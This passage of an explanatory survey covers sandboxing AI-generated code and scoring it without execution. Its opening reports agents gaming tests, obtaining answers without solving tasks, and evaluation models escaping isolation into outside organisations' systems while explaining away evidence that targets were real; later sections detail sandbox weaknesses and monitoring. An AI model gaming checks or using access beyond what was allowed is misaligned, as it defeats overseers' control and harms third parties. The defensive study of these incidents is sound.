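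In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs from about 280 SWE-bench tasks, with the test result as the reward. The agent worked in Docker containers without a network connection. According to the logs, it tried commands that make files impossible to change, which could have jammed the environment or interfered with the tests. It was probably trying things at random, since only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. Stronger agents find shortcuts that work. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), an agent got its answer without solving the task in 19 of 60 trials, which raised its score from 50% to 65%.

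The most serious cases came from cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. In July 2026, isolation failed during one such test at OpenAI, and models running with reduced safeguards broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and identifies the models' attempts to cheat on their tasks as a primary cause. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by one outside partner, in environments that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) considered the first three closer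 to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Tasks without a reachable solution seem to make this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. On ImpossibleBench, Claude models responded to such tasks by writing a special rule for the faulty test. The OpenAI agents had far more time and were better at hacking, and they caused much more damage.

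None of these incidents was discovered quickly. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took about a week after the breach to learn that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records, and the first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

### How likely harm is

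The 2026 incidents are a poor guide to the risk of an ordinary coding benchmark, because the models were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the released products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that hacking tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

Searches of other runs support this. Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe as the four known incidents. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In recent internal evaluations run inside its own sandbox, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems, although models did make use of several configuration mistakes. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of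 its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Such searches can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and missed the fourth incident.

Testing short functions, as in HumanEval, avoids nearly all of the danger that agents pose, because the model writes its answer once, before any code runs. It can't see that a test failed, look around the machine or try again. If the harness installs nothing during the run, a package name the model invented only causes an import error.

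The remaining risks are plain mistakes and harmful code that the model has learned. Endless loops and exhausted memory are the most common problems and the least serious. Programs that delete files or read credentials should be very rare, because the exercises don't call for either, but a rare event becomes likely over enough runs. If, for illustration, one generated program in 100,000 did real damage, a standard HumanEval run of 32,800 programs would have a 28% chance of including at least one damaging program. The ten million translations that Yuki and colleagues ran would include about a hundred damaging programs.

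The harm an untrusted program can do depends on where it runs. Many programmers keep access keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. A test harness run from a programmer's everyday account can give every program it tests those keys and access to the programmer's files.

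## Isolating the code

A program that only does arithmetic in its own memory can do little harm beyond keeping the processor busy. To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, it has to make a *system call*, a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The kernel carries out the request if the program's user account has permission. Sandboxes limit what a program can do through system calls. Some forbid certain calls, some hide files and processes from the program, and the strongest send its calls to a different kernel.

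Isolating code involves more than separating it from the host machine. In August 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released software for running AI agents safely. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* separates three decisions: which tools the model gets, how firmly the sandbox separates the code from the host, and what the code can contact over the network. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, code in a well-sealed virtual machine can still flood a website with requests if the machine has an open internet connection.

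### Processes with limits

The weakest level of isolation is a separate process with a time limit, as in OpenAI's HumanEval harness. Linux can also cap a process's memory, its processor time and the size of the files it writes.

This protection adds very little time. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) timed the command `echo` on a workstation. It took about 6 milliseconds inside their own sandbox, and the sandbox accounted for about 5 of them.

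Resource limits control how much a program uses, but not what it can reach. Running the program under a separate account that owns nothing puts most files out of reach but leaves the network open. The limits also apply to each process separately, so they are a poor way to control a program that starts many processes.

### A list of permitted system calls

A stricter sandbox also checks each system call against a list of allowed calls. Fu and colleagues built one, named Judge, to run contest programs against their generated tests. Judge allows 78 system calls for C and C++ programs and 312 for Python programs, because the Python interpreter needs many more. It monitors every call through a Linux facility that lets one process supervise another, and ends the program as soon as it makes a call that isn't on the list.

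Linux has fewer than 400 system calls, so the Python list excludes few of them, and Judge's other protections matter more for Python programs. Judge switches from the administrator's account to an ordinary one before it starts a program, and aborts the run if the switch fails. It cuts the program off from every network and makes the file system read-only except for one working folder. It also caps processor time and memory, and limits each file to 64 MB and the stack to 256 MB. The stack is the memory that holds a program's unfinished function calls.

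Fu and colleagues compared Judge with Firejail, a common Linux sandbox, on Python solutions to 8,234 contest problems. With 100 tests per problem, Judge took 15,514 seconds and Firejail took 28,014. With the contest sites' public tests, 7,058 solutions passed in Judge but only 6,851 passed in Firejail, so a sandbox can cause false fails by itself.

Wang and Zheng's own sandbox, Sandlock, combines a list of forbidden system calls with a newer Linux feature that restricts which folders and network ports a process can use. An ordinary user can start it without administrator rights or an image. Redis, a database that answers many small requests, handled about 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Sandlock was slower when a supervising process had to approve each network message, with a short exchange taking 55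 microseconds instead of 20.

In all these designs, permitted system calls still go directly to the host's kernel, so the program could exploit a flaw in the kernel code that handles them. Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from the threats Sandlock covers, and recommend small virtual machines for hostile code on shared machines.

### Containers

A container uses two other Linux features. *Namespaces* give a group of processes its own view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network connections. *Control groups* cap the memory, processor time and number of processes for the whole group, so a program can't get around the limits by starting many others.

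In Wang and Zheng's test, Docker took roughly a quarter of a second to run `echo`, about 44 times as long as Sandlock, and Redis ran at about 76% of its normal speed. The Redis figure applies to software that handles a constant stream of network requests. Code that mostly computes makes few system calls and should slow down far less.

Memory rarely limits how many containers can run at once. The containers in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) each used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at peak. At the higher figure, 512 of them need about 100 GB, or 5% of the memory on the 2 TB machine that ran them.

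A container's weakness is that it shares the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a guide to securing AI agents, warns that a single kernel flaw can be enough for code to escape, and recommends a stronger boundary for agents that run generated code. The container's settings matter too. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. A safer configuration runs the code as an ordinary user, removes special privileges, makes the main file system read-only, and refers to the image by its exact fingerprint so that nobody can replace it unnoticed.

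SWE-MiniSandbox, the container-free system from Yuan and colleagues, uses only some of these mechanisms. It creates a namespace for each task and makes the task's private folder its root directory. Setting up this isolation and the terminal sessions took about 8 of the 24 seconds of preparation.

The method lacks several protections. It doesn't set up control groups, so one task can take memory from the others. It also makes some of the host's folders available in every sandbox, including the shared Python installations and system folders such as `/root`, the administrator's home directory. The tasks share the host's kernel, as containers do, and the network controls are less flexible than Docker's. Code from a model in training is untrusted, so Yuan and colleagues' warning applies to it, and the method is best used inside a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value.

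### A kernel in user space

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, places a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program. When the code in the container makes a system call, gVisor's kernel handles it and makes its own, narrower set of calls to the host.

Chen and colleagues chose gVisor to sandbox the original HumanEval experiments in 2021. The sandbox was meant to stop generated programs from changing the host or network, staying on them after the run, reading sensitive resources, or sending data out. They rejected plain Docker because containers can share resources with their host, so a malicious container might compromise the host. gVisor also fitted into Kubernetes, the software for managing containers across many machines that OpenAI already used for training. To protect neighbouring machines, they added firewall rules that blocked all connections in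 or out except those needed to control the experiment.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how much of the host's kernel each kind of isolation uses. They ran the same two jobs, a trivial command and a short data-analysis script, in five sandbox products on one Linux machine and counted the different system calls that the isolation software made to the host. A plain container made 57 for the trivial command and 62 for the script. gVisor made 33 and 41. Firecracker, a small virtual machine, made 13 for both.

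Code that can make fewer kinds of system call can reach less kernel code, but the number of kinds is a rough measure of risk because some calls are much riskier than others. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared the products in five other ways and chose not to combine the results into one ranking.

gVisor slows down work that makes many system calls, such as building a large project from thousands of small files. Its kernel is also a reimplementation of Linux, so some build tools that depend on fine details of the original may fail.

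### Small virtual machines

A small virtual machine, or *microVM*, has its own complete kernel and is isolated from the host by the processor's virtualisation features. Firecracker is one example. Kata Containers starts a microVM around each group of containers, so an evaluator can keep using the same container images. According to a University of Cambridge developer guide, code that escapes from a container reaches the host's kernel directly, while code in a microVM would first have to get through the virtualisation.

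Docker now runs AI agents in microVMs. The agent has administrator rights inside its microVM but can reach only what the user shares from the host. If the user shares a project folder directly, the agent edits the real files, so a mistake can damage the user's work no matter how well the microVM isolates the rest of the computer.

METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the instructions for its evaluation system, Hawk, documents the practical drawbacks. In Hawk's usual type of microVM, each service gets a fixed amount of memory and processor time and can't exceed it even briefly. The default is normally 2 GB and half a processor core. Programs built for 32-bit processors don't run by default, and web browsers fail unless the task turns off their built-in sandbox. None of Hawk's stronger sandboxes, including gVisor, gives code access to a graphics processor.

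Slowness in a microVM may not come from the microVM itself. At METR, a loop that started one program after another managed about 35 starts per second in a strict Kata configuration and about 410 in a more open one. Both configurations used microVMs, but the strict one records each program start before letting it proceed. The difference disappeared when 64 such loops ran at once.

The design also protects less if the software is old. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that some products adopted new versions of their isolation software immediately, while others lagged by more than 471 days.

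The table summarises the five levels. Wang and Zheng measured the first three start-up times and listed the last two as approximations.

| Level | Kernel that handles the program's calls | Start of a trivial command | Kinds of call made to the host | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process with limits | the host's | 1 ms | any | none |
| List of permitted calls | the host's | 6 ms | those on the list | none measurable with Redis |
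| Container | the host's | 260 ms | 57 to 62 | Redis at 76% of normal speed, 50 to 200 MB of memory |
| gVisor | a second kernel in user space | 200 ms | 33 to 41 | slower with many system calls |
| MicroVM | its own | 100 ms | 13 (Firecracker) | memory often reserved in advance |

The table doesn't show that a virtual machine starts faster than a container, because the Docker figure covers everything from the command to the finished output and the Firecracker figure probably covers less. Loading packages and data usually takes longer than starting either one. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortened this stage by keeping a set of small snapshots, or saved copies of sandboxes, with different groups of common packages already loaded. Start-up became 3 to 22 times faster and whole runs 1.3 to 3.3 times faster than with existing methods that used the same storage. Preparing a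 sandbox for a real project can take a minute or more, so a 100-millisecond difference in start-up time is seldom a good reason to choose weaker isolation.

### Network, files, credentials and limits

The best default is no network connection. Hawk's sandboxes start without internet access. In its `strict` mode, the evaluator can list the exact names of the hosts an evaluation needs, and code can normally reach them only through the two standard web ports. A task can't add to this list. If Hawk can't apply one of the strict controls, it stops the run with an error.

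A sandbox's network rules don't cover tools, such as web search, that some AI companies run on their own servers. METR advises evaluators to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access.

A list of approved hosts also doesn't restrict what the code does on those hosts, so the code may be able to upload data to a site that was approved for downloads. Sandlock can check the type of each web request and the page requested, so an evaluator can allow downloads from a site but block uploads to it. For encrypted traffic, the sandboxed program must trust a certificate that lets Sandlock read the requests.

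Installing packages and running tests need different permissions, so an evaluator can separate them. The installation step connects to an approved source and writes the packages to disk, and the harness closes the connection before any test runs. The generated code may still name packages that the model invented, so the installation should use a reviewed list of packages and versions instead of the names in that code.

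The safest arrangement is a read-only file system with one writable folder that the harness deletes after the run. If the code needs input data, it should get a read-only copy. Sandlock can also capture every file change during a run so the user can inspect the changes and then keep or discard them.

A sandbox should hold no passwords or access keys, because code running inside could leak them. This is easier if the harness stays outside. AISI's Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, runs outside the sandbox and sends in only the model's commands, so the API key used to call the model never enters. Cluster software such as Kubernetes may automatically add an access token to each container, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends turning this off. Ordinary settings can also reveal information. In a 2026 AISI test, an agent worked out the organisation's name and its operator's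 full name from inside a sandbox.

Limits on time, memory, disk space and the number of processes should apply to the sandbox as a whole. Each run should get a new sandbox, partly because a reused one can pass one user's data to the next. Keeping a few sandboxes started in advance makes this practical.

### The package service as part of the threat

Many organisations compromise between open network access and none by running a *package mirror*, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages. Code in a sandbox can install software from the mirror without contacting the internet.

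However, a mirror usually has an internet connection, which it uses to fetch packages it doesn't yet hold, and it also accepts requests from the sandboxes. A flaw in the mirror can therefore undo the network isolation of every sandbox that uses it, even if the sandboxes work perfectly. A mirror that many runs share can also carry information from one run to another. The evaluator should include the mirror in the threat model, along with the host machine, and assume that the code in the sandbox may try to misuse it.

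In its plan of action after the July 2026 incident, OpenAI writes that the evaluations had no direct internet access, but that this wasn't enough because the code could reach shared services and other connected systems.

The simplest protection is to install every package in the image beforehand and run no mirror. If some tasks must install packages during the run, the evaluator can load a fixed, reviewed set onto a separate mirror with no internet access, and let sandboxes download from it but not store anything on it.

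OpenAI's changes go further, because it assumes that any single part may fail. It now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two layers restrict the code's network access, one at the sandbox and the other in the wider cluster. High-risk code gets no direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that provides stored copies of web content for tasks that need it. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still reach, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network rules. The two network layers help only while they stay independent, because if one account could change both, a single stolen password would defeat them.

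The plan also covers stopping a run that goes wrong, since it took OpenAI about a week to trace the breach to its own agents. The company is developing tools that can simultaneously halt all evaluations of a certain type, or all those with a certain agent or task. Automatic monitors check the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Some of the measures were still under development when OpenAI published the plan.

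### Checking a sandbox before use

A typing error in a configuration file or a changed default can make a sandbox weaker than intended. Rabin and colleagues wrote SandboxEval to test the sandbox itself. Its 51 short Python programs each attempt something that malicious code might attempt, and they work on any Linux system. An evaluator runs them where the generated code would run and records each attempt as successful, denied or unclear.

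Rabin and colleagues tried it on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor containers under an ordinary user account. It blocks nearly all network traffic, limits time and resources, and gives the code only read-only copies of data.

| What the programs attempt | Number | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read details of the system, such as memory, users and environment variables | 10 | Most succeeded |
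| Explore folders and read who owns the files | 9 | Succeeded, but only within the container |
| Create, change or delete files and change their permissions | 17 | Only `/proc` and `/tmp` were writable |
| Contact the outside, for example by web, email or cloud storage | 8 | All denied |
| Exhaust resources, gain administrator rights or shut the system down | 7 | All denied |

The most useful finding, in the first row, was that the code could read environment variables that included keys and network addresses. Rabin and colleagues reviewed whether the container needed them. Most of the other successful attempts were harmless, because a program normally needs to know things like the time zone and its own folder. An evaluator should therefore decide beforehand which attempts ought to fail, instead of aiming for 51 denials.

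Rabin and colleagues also ran the programs directly on a research laptop. All the outside connections that Dyff had blocked succeeded there, as did the attempts to shut the machine down. They report from experience that some researchers run generated code on their own laptops with few or no protections.

A denial in SandboxEval is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because Rabin and colleagues often tested a harmless stand-in to avoid damage. They checked whether the account had permission to change a file without changing it, and they treated a blocked connection as a sign that sending data would also fail. The programs also don't test for flaws in the kernel or in shared services such as a package mirror, so a sandbox could pass every test and still have the weakness behind the July incident.

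Results can also look worse than they are. METR points out that some system settings that a plain container locks appear open inside gVisor. These settings belong to gVisor's own kernel, so changing them doesn't affect the host. The important result is whether the code reached the host.

The check is quick, so it is worth repeating after every configuration change. METR also recommends doing a small trial run before a large one, then checking which hosts the sandbox can actually reach.

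### Two set-ups side by side

The right combination depends mostly on whether the model can react to what its code does. The table compares a HumanEval run on one machine with a benchmark in which an agent fixes bugs in 500 projects. The agent's limits are those that Dan and colleagues and the Center for AI Safety used on SWE-bench Pro. The 512 MB limit for the short functions is an example.

| | 164 short functions | Agent in 500 projects |
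|---|---|---|
| Model's part | Writes each answer once, before any code runs | Runs commands and reacts to the results |
| Host isolation | gVisor | MicroVM |
| Network | None | None, except approved hosts for the few tasks that need them |
| Packages | Standard Python installation | Installed in each project's image beforehand |
| Credentials | None; the answers arrive in a file | None; the harness contacts the model from outside |
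| Files | Read-only, with one small temporary folder | A writable copy of the project |
| Limits | 4 seconds and 512 MB per program | 50 minutes, 8 cores and 16 GB per task |
| New sandbox | For each program | For each task, and again for grading |
| Supervision | Time limits are enough | Command logs, alerts and one command that stops every run |

In the first set-up, the evaluator collects and saves all the model's answers before starting a sandbox. The machine that runs the code then needs no access key or connection to the model. Starting 164 gVisor sandboxes takes about 33 seconds, at about 0.2 seconds each. Even if the programs ran one at a time and each reached its time limit, the whole run would finish in about 11 minutes.

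With 200 answers per problem, the number of programs rises to 32,800 and the total start-up time to 1.8 hours, or about 7 minutes with 16 sandboxes running at once. The programs in those 16 sandboxes would need at most 8 GB of memory. Reusing one sandbox for many programs would save most of the 7 minutes, but a program could then leave files that change a later result. A plain container without network access would probably be enough for these exercises on a machine that holds nothing of value, but gVisor adds so little overhead here that there is hardly a reason to leave it out.

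The agent needs the stronger boundary because it has up to 50 minutes to react to its results. Start-up time is negligible. Booting 1,000 microVMs, two per task, takes less than two minutes in total at 0.1 seconds each, while the agents need about 4 hours to work through 500 tasks, 32 at a time, at the pace Du and colleagues measured.

Running 32 tasks at once takes 256 processor cores and 512 GB of memory, or four machines with 64 cores and 128 GB each. Tasks in containers can use memory that other tasks leave free, so an evaluator can often fit more tasks on a machine. Many microVMs reserve their full share of memory from the start, which is probably the largest running cost of their stronger isolation.

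Both set-ups need the same two checks before the first model runs. The first is to run SandboxEval, with a list of the attempts that should fail, and the second is to run every reference solution inside the finished sandbox. If the tests for each project take about 36 seconds, as they did on average for Du and colleagues, testing all 500 projects takes 5 hours one at a time, or under 10 minutes with 32 running at once. HumanEval's 164 solutions take seconds to run once their sandboxes have started.

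Some of the 500 projects will probably fail this second check because of the sandbox. A test may download a file, start a browser or use a 32-bit program. Hawk lets evaluators choose the isolation for each task, so they don't have to loosen the settings for the whole benchmark. A project whose tests start a browser can run in gVisor, which supports the browser's built-in sandbox, while the rest stay in microVMs.

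## Judging code without running it

Soon after HumanEval made running the code the standard, researchers began proposing methods that avoid tests, execution or both.

### The case against running code

*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to avoid running generated code. Few datasets have tests because writing them by hand takes so much labour, and generated code is a security threat, so it has to run in a sandbox, which makes repeated experiments cumbersome. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) adds that every task has its own dependencies and that running every program on every test takes a lot of computing time. It also warns that generated code might delete files or plant a virus, especially if somebody has attacked the model's training data.

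Saving computing time is a weak reason to avoid running short programs. OpenAI's harness finishes a full HumanEval run in minutes, and a neural network that scores the same programs needs computing time too. The other reasons became more pressing when benchmarks moved from short functions to whole projects. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Dockerless* that many private, corporate and older codebases have no reproducible environment or no thorough tests, so running tests on them is unreliable or impossible. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) also object in *SWE-RM* that a plain pass or fail doesn't distinguish a nearly correct solution from a hopeless one.

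The most studied approach is to use a language model as the judge. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that did this in software engineering. One was from 2023, 15 were from 2024 and 26 were from 2025, up to August.

Researchers usually evaluate these methods by comparing their scores with test results, so faults in the tests affect the evaluation. If a method correctly rejects a program that passes only because the tests are incomplete, the comparison counts the rejection as an error.

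### Similarity to a reference solution

The oldest approach compares the generated program with a reference solution. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, was a poor measure of correctness in the Codex experiments. CodeBLEU, from 2020, also compares the programs' *syntax trees*, which show how the parts of a program nest inside each other, and their *data flow*, meaning which values each variable depends on.

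Dong and colleagues show how little this can help. Their reference solution is a bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. They scored two other versions against it:

| Program | Result when run | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference with `=` in place of `>` in the comparison | Syntax error | 0.961 | 0.884 |
| A bubble sort with other variable names that stops early once the list is sorted | Correct | 0.204 | 0.265 |

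CodeBLEU narrows the gap slightly but still scores the program that can't start much higher. A simple syntax check would have rejected that program without running it.

CodeBERTScore compares meaning instead of exact words. It uses CodeBERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of code to fill in hidden words. CodeBERT turns each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the code around it. Tokens that play similar roles get similar vectors, even if one is called `total` and the other `result`.

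The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the task description in front of each program and run both texts through the network.
2. Discard the vectors for the description and for punctuation, but keep those for arithmetic operators.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every remaining token in one program with every token in the other. It is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction.
4. Match each token to the most similar one in the other program, and average these best matches.

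Averaging over the generated program's tokens gives the *precision*, P, which is low if the program contains things that the reference lacks. Averaging over the reference's tokens gives the *recall*, R, which is low if something is missing. Two formulas combine them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

F3 gives more weight to recall. Suppose the reference is `return a + b`, the generated code is `return a`, and the similarities are as follows (the numbers are invented for illustration):

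| | return | a | + | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **return** | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| **a** | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The rows are the generated tokens. Their best matches are 0.95 and 0.90, which average to a P of 0.925. The best matches for the four reference tokens are 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.75, which average to an R of 0.75. F1 is then 0.83 and F3 is 0.76. Both scores are fairly high even though the program leaves out the required addition.

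CodeBERTScore handles some cases that BLEU gets wrong. In one Java example, the reference solution returns the position of an item in a list. One candidate copies the reference's loop but returns only true or false, and another finds the right position with a different kind of loop. BLEU scores the wrong candidate higher, while CodeBERTScore scores the correct one higher.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with test results on Codex's solutions to HumanEval in four languages, using the MultiPL-E translations. The table shows Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. METEOR is a word-matching measure from machine translation, published in 2005.

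| Measure | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

CodeBERTScore did better than BLEU and CodeBLEU in every language, but METEOR was slightly ahead of it in Java and JavaScript and close behind in the other two. On this evidence, CodeBERTScore's neural network offered little improvement over METEOR's careful word matching. CodeBLEU did worse than plain BLEU in Python.

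Similarity measures need only a reference solution for each task, but they don't give a pass or fail result. Zhou and colleagues say that a program's rank matters more than its score, so no particular score means "correct", and an evaluator can't compute pass@k from it. Setting up the measure also used some test results, because the best layer to take the vectors from differed by language (layer 7 for Java and 11 for JavaScript).

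### Predicting the share of tests passed

Dong and colleagues trained CodeScore, a model that predicts a generated program's test results. It reads the program with the task description, a reference solution or both. It then estimates the *pass ratio*, which is the share of tests the program would pass, and the probability that the program runs on all the test inputs without crashing. The second estimate separates programs that crash from programs that run but get every answer wrong, since both have a pass ratio of 0.

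Dong and colleagues made the training examples by running programs that several language models had written for three sets of exercises, including HumanEval. They built more than 100 tests per task, much as EvalPlus does, and ran every program on them. The largest of the three sets has 267,162 training examples. If a program passes 60 of 100 tests and the model predicts 0.7, the training penalty is the squared difference between 0.7 and 0.6, which is 0.01.

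Dong and colleagues report that CodeScore's correlation with test results was up to 0.59 higher than that of other measures, though the typical advantage was smaller. A high correlation doesn't mean that CodeScore recognises correct programs. A program that passes 95 of 100 tests gets a pass ratio of 0.95 but is still wrong. In the test portion of the largest dataset, only about one program in 900 passed every test, so a model could achieve a high correlation there just by ranking incorrect programs by the share of tests they pass.

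The trained model can judge a new program without tests, an environment or a sandbox, and the version that reads only the description doesn't need a reference solution either. But Dong and colleagues needed all of these to train it. This shifts the work from the evaluator to the model's developer, which saves effort only if the model stays accurate on new kinds of tasks.

### Asking a language model

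An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that needs no special training. The evaluator sends it the task and the program and asks whether the program is correct. In Crupi, Tufano and colleagues' *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the prompt contains the task description, the function's signature and the candidate program. With the best of the paper's four prompts, the evaluator first tells the judge to reason step by step, then feeds the reasoning back and asks for a yes or no. A good judge would notice that the version of `has_close_elements` without `sorted` compares only neighbouring numbers.

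Judging code without running it removes the need for test suites, isolation and a reference solution, so the main question is how accurate the verdicts are. Crupi and colleagues used CoderEval, a set of 230 Java and 230 Python tasks with tests. They first dropped tasks whose reference solution failed the tests, and tasks where an empty function or one that returned a fixed value passed them. This left 184 Java and 190 Python tasks. Eight language models wrote solutions, and each model then judged all the solutions, including its own and the human-written references.

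Even the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, performed poorly. Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and the test results was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model accepted 72% of the correct Java programs but also 50% of the wrong ones. For Python, it accepted 46% of the correct programs and 35% of the wrong ones.

Errors of this size can hide most of the difference between two models. Suppose one model solves 30% of the Java tasks and another solves 70%. A judge that accepts 72% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones would score them 57% and 65%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to about 9.

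Crupi and colleagues also examined why the judges made mistakes. When judges rejected correct programs, the most common reason (33%) was an invented fault, such as an error in a line that wasn't in the program. When they accepted incorrect ones, they had most often missed a bug (37%) or lacked information about the surrounding project (32%).

In a further experiment, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct programs that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and made two altered versions of each, one with a small bug and one with a change that didn't affect its behavior, such as a renamed variable. Both models rejected at least 88% of the versions with bugs, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% in Python. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 36% of the bug-free altered versions in Python and 21% in Java, so some of its success with the bugs may come from a tendency to reject altered code.

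These models are now old. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges, including newer *thinking models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer. It used 5,352 pairs of responses to recent programming-contest problems, covering writing code, repairing faulty code and writing tests. In each pair, one response had passed the tests and the other had failed. The judge had to pick the correct one, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the judges.

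| Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 82 | 85 | 79 | 82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 79 | 83 | 77 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 71 | 72 | 54 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 66 | 53 | 59 |
| Self-Taught-70B, trained as a judge | 57 | 60 | 52 | 56 |

Thinking helped more than size or special training. The small Qwen3-8B did better than a judge almost nine times its size.

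Choosing between two programs is easier than judging one, because the judge knows that exactly one is correct. When Jiang and colleagues had judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, about half the pairs ended in a tie. Qwen3-32B scored the correct program higher in 39% of pairs, lower in 11%, and the same in 49%. An evaluator who wants a pass rate has to judge programs one at a time, so the accuracies in the table probably overstate how well a judge would do this.

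Jiang and colleagues also tried a harder test, in which the judge had to prefer a correct program to every wrong one among five attempts at the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 82% of the time for programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of the time for its own. No other judge got above 44% on Gemini's programs, so Gemini probably scored low because the stronger programmer's mistakes are harder to spot, rather than because it has particular trouble with its own. If so, judges are least reliable for the stronger models, which evaluators most want to compare.

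### What sways a judge

A judge's verdict can depend on factors unrelated to correctness. In CodeJudgeBench, swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer whichever program came second. An evaluator can reduce this effect by asking the judge again with the order reversed, as Jiang and colleagues did, but this doubles the number of judge calls.

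Variable names and comments also affect judges' verdicts. In an experiment in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), judges gave Python programs higher scores when random characters replaced the variable names, though a human reader would find such code harder to follow. The effect grew as the names got longer, up to 48 characters. In CodeJudgeBench, removing comments lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point, and including the model's full response, with its explanations, raised it by about the same amount. The explanations may help the judge understand the code, but they also give a persuasive model a way to influence the verdict.

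Crupi and colleagues checked whether judges favour their own code. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own Java programs only negligibly more than those of other models. Its bias against human code was much larger: it rejected 47% of the human-written Java solutions, although all of them passed the tests. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. An evaluator who uses such a judge to compare a model with human programmers would underrate the humans.

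Newer judges are often too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on HumanEval and two other sets of short programs, and found that they often rejected correct code. More elaborate prompts made this worse. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-4o accepted none of the wrong programs from HumanEval but rejected more of the correct ones. One cause may be that judges require more than the task does. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a judge was too strict partly because it required unnecessary error handling.

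The same paper describes a 2026 test of twelve current models on Verilog hardware designs, where simulation established which designs were correct. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Some current models are therefore good enough to be useful judges on such tasks, and an evaluator has to measure a model's false rejections before relying on it.

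When agents judge changes to whole projects, they can make the opposite error and accept bad patches. In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents read a project and predict, without running anything, whether a patch would pass its tests. They measured how well the agents identified bad patches with an F1 score, which combines the share of rejections that were right and the share of bad patches that were rejected. An ordinary agent based on the model GLM-5 scored only 0.256, and one based on Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.032, so it caught almost none.

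He and colleagues then changed the software around the models. The agent had to file each finding in a fixed form, and the software checked that any file and line it cited existed. It also rejected any verdict that contradicted the findings or left a required question open. The scores rose to 0.543 and 0.496, a large improvement, but the software can confirm only that a cited line exists, not that the agent has understood it.

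### Checklists for each task

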